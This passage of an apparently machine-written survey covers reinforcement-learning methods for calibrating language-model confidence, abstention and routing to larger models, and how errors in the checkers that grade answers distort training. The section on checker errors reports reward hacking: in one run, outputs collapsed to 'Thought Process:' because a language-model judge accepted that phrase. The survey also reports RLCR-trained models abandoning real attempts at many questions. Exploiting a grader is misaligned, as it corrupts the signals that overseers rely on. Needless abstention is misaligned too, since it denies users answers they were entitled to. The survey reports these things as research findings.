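| Qwen2.5 3B | Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.53 | 34.8% | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | RLCR | 22.3% | 0.09 | 21.2% | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | RLCR, one-third penalty | 44.5% | 0.31 | 35.8% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.30 | 36.6% | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Correctness only | 61.1% | 0.36 | 40.7% | 0.44 |
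| Qwen2.5 7B | RLCR | 65.2% | 0.22 | 24.4% | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RLCR, one-third penalty | 67.7% | 0.28 | 40.5% | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Margin-separated | 69.3% | 0.24 | 40.9% | 0.15 |

RLCR has by far the lowest ECE on SimpleQA and an AUROC above 0.9, but the trained model no longer makes a real attempt at many of the questions. Both rewards with a gap kept accuracy and still cut calibration error substantially. Their results are similar, so having a gap seems to matter more than the exact formula.

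The margin-separated reward also improved the calibration of an agent that solves mathematics problems with Python. ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500, but remained high on AIME 2024, where it fell from 0.69 to 0.57.

On long agent tasks, early confidence is a poor predictor of the outcome. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents halfway through a task were 77% confident on average, although only 31% of the tasks succeeded. At the end, average confidence was 65% and expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.34. Small risks also add up. If each of 20 independent steps has a 97% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is only 54%. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore scores the confidence of the whole run, using the last, average or lowest confidence.

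*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that methods such as RLCR train confidence in a single output, not in an agent's eventual success. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) leave the agent unchanged and train a small external model on features of the whole run. They report better calibration and discrimination than their baselines on eight benchmarks.

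### Answering from retrieved documents

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer from five retrieved Wikipedia passages or abstain. It measures confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the response. Higher confidence raises the reward for a correct answer, from 0.5 up to 1, and lowers the reward for a wrong one, from −1 down to −1.5.

The reward for abstaining depends on how the other rollouts did. CalibraRL starts by treating every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates this belief using the attempts in the group. If P is the resulting probability that accuracy on the question is below a threshold, normally 0.5, each abstention earns

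0.5 × (2P − 1)

Under CalibraRL, if the group has one attempt and it is wrong, P is 0.75 and the reward for abstaining is 0.25. If all of five attempts are wrong, P is 0.98 and the reward is 0.48. If four are right and one is wrong, the reward is −0.39. TIAR's reward for abstaining would be 1 in both all-wrong cases, because it uses only the share of attempts that are right.

The next table compares CalibraRL with TruthRL's fixed rewards. The shares are calculated from the published accuracy and error figures.

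| Model and questions | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, NQ | TruthRL | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, NQ | CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | TruthRL | 59.6% | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | CalibraRL | 63.2% | 15.4% | 21.4% |

On NQ, Llama lost about one correct answer for each error it avoided, which is no gain for a user who values a correct answer as much as avoiding an error. On TriviaQA, Qwen clearly improved, getting more answers right while abstaining as often as before.

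Changing the threshold among 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 had uneven effects, and no setting was best throughout. One reason may be that the abstention reward always stays between −0.5 and 0.5. Leaving aside the confidence penalty, this means that the chance of being right at which answering and abstaining have equal expected reward is always between 25% and 75%, whatever the threshold.

ECE fell by 31% on average compared with the untrained models, partly because the trained models were more accurate on the questions they chose to answer. Transfer was uneven. After training on TriviaQA, Llama gave more right answers than wrong ones on NQ but slightly more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA.

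### Confidence for each sentence

A long answer can mix true and false statements, so a single confidence score for the whole answer is of little use. *LoVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence. Because a program can't check these sentences against an answer key, a language model scores the factuality of each one from 0 to 1, using evidence such as a Wikipedia page or search results. The reward for the stated confidence is a rescaled logarithmic score, with this factuality score f in place of the usual 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect.

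GPT-4o checked facts in the tests, but it would have been too expensive to run throughout GRPO training, so a copy of the model being trained replaced it there. The researchers also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses prepared in advance. The two responses in each pair had the same sentences, but one used GPT-4o's scores as its confidences and the other used random numbers.

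The table shows results for Llama 3 8B rating sentences in a fixed text. Training used only WildHallucinations, a set of topics from real chatbot conversations. Rank correlation measures how well the order of the confidences matches the order of the factuality scores.

| Confidence from | Calibration error, WildHallucinations | Rank correlation | Calibration error, biographies | Rank correlation |
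|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Agreement among samples (LUQ) | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| GRPO | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.66 |

The models trained with LoVeC ranked sentences about as well as LUQ, which compares several complete answers, and were far better calibrated and about 20 times faster. The improvement carried over to biographies, although these still consist of short factual statements that a reader can look up. Combining LoVeC with LUQ raised the rank correlation by about another 0.05, so the two methods capture partly different information.

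A reward for confidence alone could encourage a model to write only obvious sentences. The researchers added a reward for informativeness and found no loss of length or factual accuracy. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) splits answers into individual claims, trains the model's confidence in each, and then trains for factual accuracy. It reports up to 39.9% better claim accuracy on biographies.

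### Handing hard questions to a larger model

Confidence can also save money. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes COREA, in which a 7-billion-parameter model answers first and states its confidence. If that confidence is below a threshold, a 32-billion-parameter model answers instead. Training rewards the small model for answering correctly and for stating a confidence close to the accuracy of its group of answers to the question.

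The threshold in the table is the large model's own accuracy. Costs assume that the price per token grows with the number of parameters.

| Questions | Small model alone | Large model alone | COREA | Handed over | Cost compared with large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath (training subject) | 56.6% | 69.0% | 67.5% | 59.9% | −6.7% |
| Other mathematics | 72.1% | 79.6% | 77.9% | 35.5% | −21.5% |
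| Science and common sense | 64.7% | 71.4% | 69.7% | 59.0% | −16.8% |

The savings are modest because the small model costs about a quarter as much as the large one and has to attempt every question. A bigger price difference would save more.

Lowering the threshold from 0.69 to 0.4 on DeepMath cut costs by a further 14% and accuracy by only 0.6 points. The large model's average accuracy is probably too strict a threshold. Questions on which the small model has low confidence are also harder for the large one, so handing them over improves accuracy less than the large model's average would imply. Comparing both models on the same labelled questions would give a better threshold.

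### When the checker is wrong

All these rewards teach the model to predict the checker's verdict, which isn't always the truth. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of checker errors and give a formula for the average verdict. Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b. If the chance of being right is q, a proper scoring rule then has its best expected value when the model states

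a + (1 − a − b)q

The table applies this to two checkers that the survey describes for MATH-500. One, a rule-based program, rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The other, a language model, rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

| True chance of being right | Best stated confidence, rule-based checker | Best stated confidence, language-model checker |
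|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 34% |
| 50% | 45% | 59% |
| 90% | 81% | 79% |
| 100% | 90% | 84% |

Under either checker, a model that was certain and right would learn to state some doubt. Testing it with the same checker wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model's confidence would match the checker's verdicts. These figures come from the formula, not from a training experiment.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes checker errors in practice as systematic. For example, a program may reject every answer in an unexpected format. If errors were random instead, they would leave the ranking of answers by confidence intact, and a developer who knew how often the checker accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones could correct the stated confidence afterwards. Error rates also vary by subject. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics,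 but only 35% to 58% in general science. A model that was always right about science could therefore learn to state about 50% confidence.

Averaging over a group of rollouts doesn't remove checker errors, because the same error often affects many rollouts in the group. The worst errors are the ones a model can learn to trigger. In one run covered by the survey, 94% of outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:" because a language-model judge accepted it. A model that triggers such an error could state 100% confidence and get a perfect calibration score.

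### Does the number reflect anything inside the model?

A model could state sensible confidence scores by assessing its own answer, or by learning which scores usually fit which kinds of question. The second method would probably fail on unfamiliar questions.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found evidence that stated confidence reflects a real assessment of the answer in models with no special confidence training. The researchers altered or swapped internal activations at different points in the text and observed how the stated number changed. Information about confidence appeared around the answer, was stored just after it, and was retrieved when the model wrote the number. This information also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

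*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that trained confidence holds up. Chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right, even though their internal activations carried information about correctness. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that the internal direction tracking correctness is at right angles to the one tracking stated confidence.

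These findings are compatible if models assess their answers but translate the assessment badly into numbers. Guo and colleagues support this view. They found that training a model with the RLCR reward mainly sharpened its late layers, where it turns existing information into a confidence number. COREA's results also fit. After training only on correctness, a model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level, while a probe of its activations had an AUROC of 0.72. The stated confidence of the model trained to report confidence also had an AUROC of 0.72.

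Training a model to express its confidence more accurately can't help if there is little information about correctness to express. In Lee and Lee's comparison, the classifier's AUROC on the 7B model's answers fell from 0.72 in mathematics to 0.51, close to chance, on other subjects, so the failure to transfer isn't specific to the confidence numbers a model states.

### Abstention in frontier models

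Public evidence on the strongest models mostly concerns abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a benchmark of factual questions that penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and according to Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, a score of 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore subtracts as much as a right answer adds (an error penalty of 1), so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

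The best score in the original paper was 4.8. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. If the index is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, the model was wrong on about 12% of questions and gave no full answer to about 9%. Fable 5.1 had an index of 43 and an accuracy of 67%, which implies about 24% wrong and 9% without a full answer. The newer model abstained about as often, so it made half as many errors mainly because it knew more of the answers.

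A model can lead the index without being unusually cautious. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on an earlier release, notes that Claude Fable 5 led on both the index and accuracy but ranked 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know the right one. A low error rate alone isn't enough to lead the index. At one point a model with 1 billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%, which a model can achieve by declining almost everything it doesn't know.

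Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and gives more right and more wrong answers. Its net score is slightly lower, which suggests that just under half of the extra answers were right. Such figures don't show which reward produced the behaviour. A model may abstain less because its developer changed the penalty for errors, or because other training made it more willing to guess.
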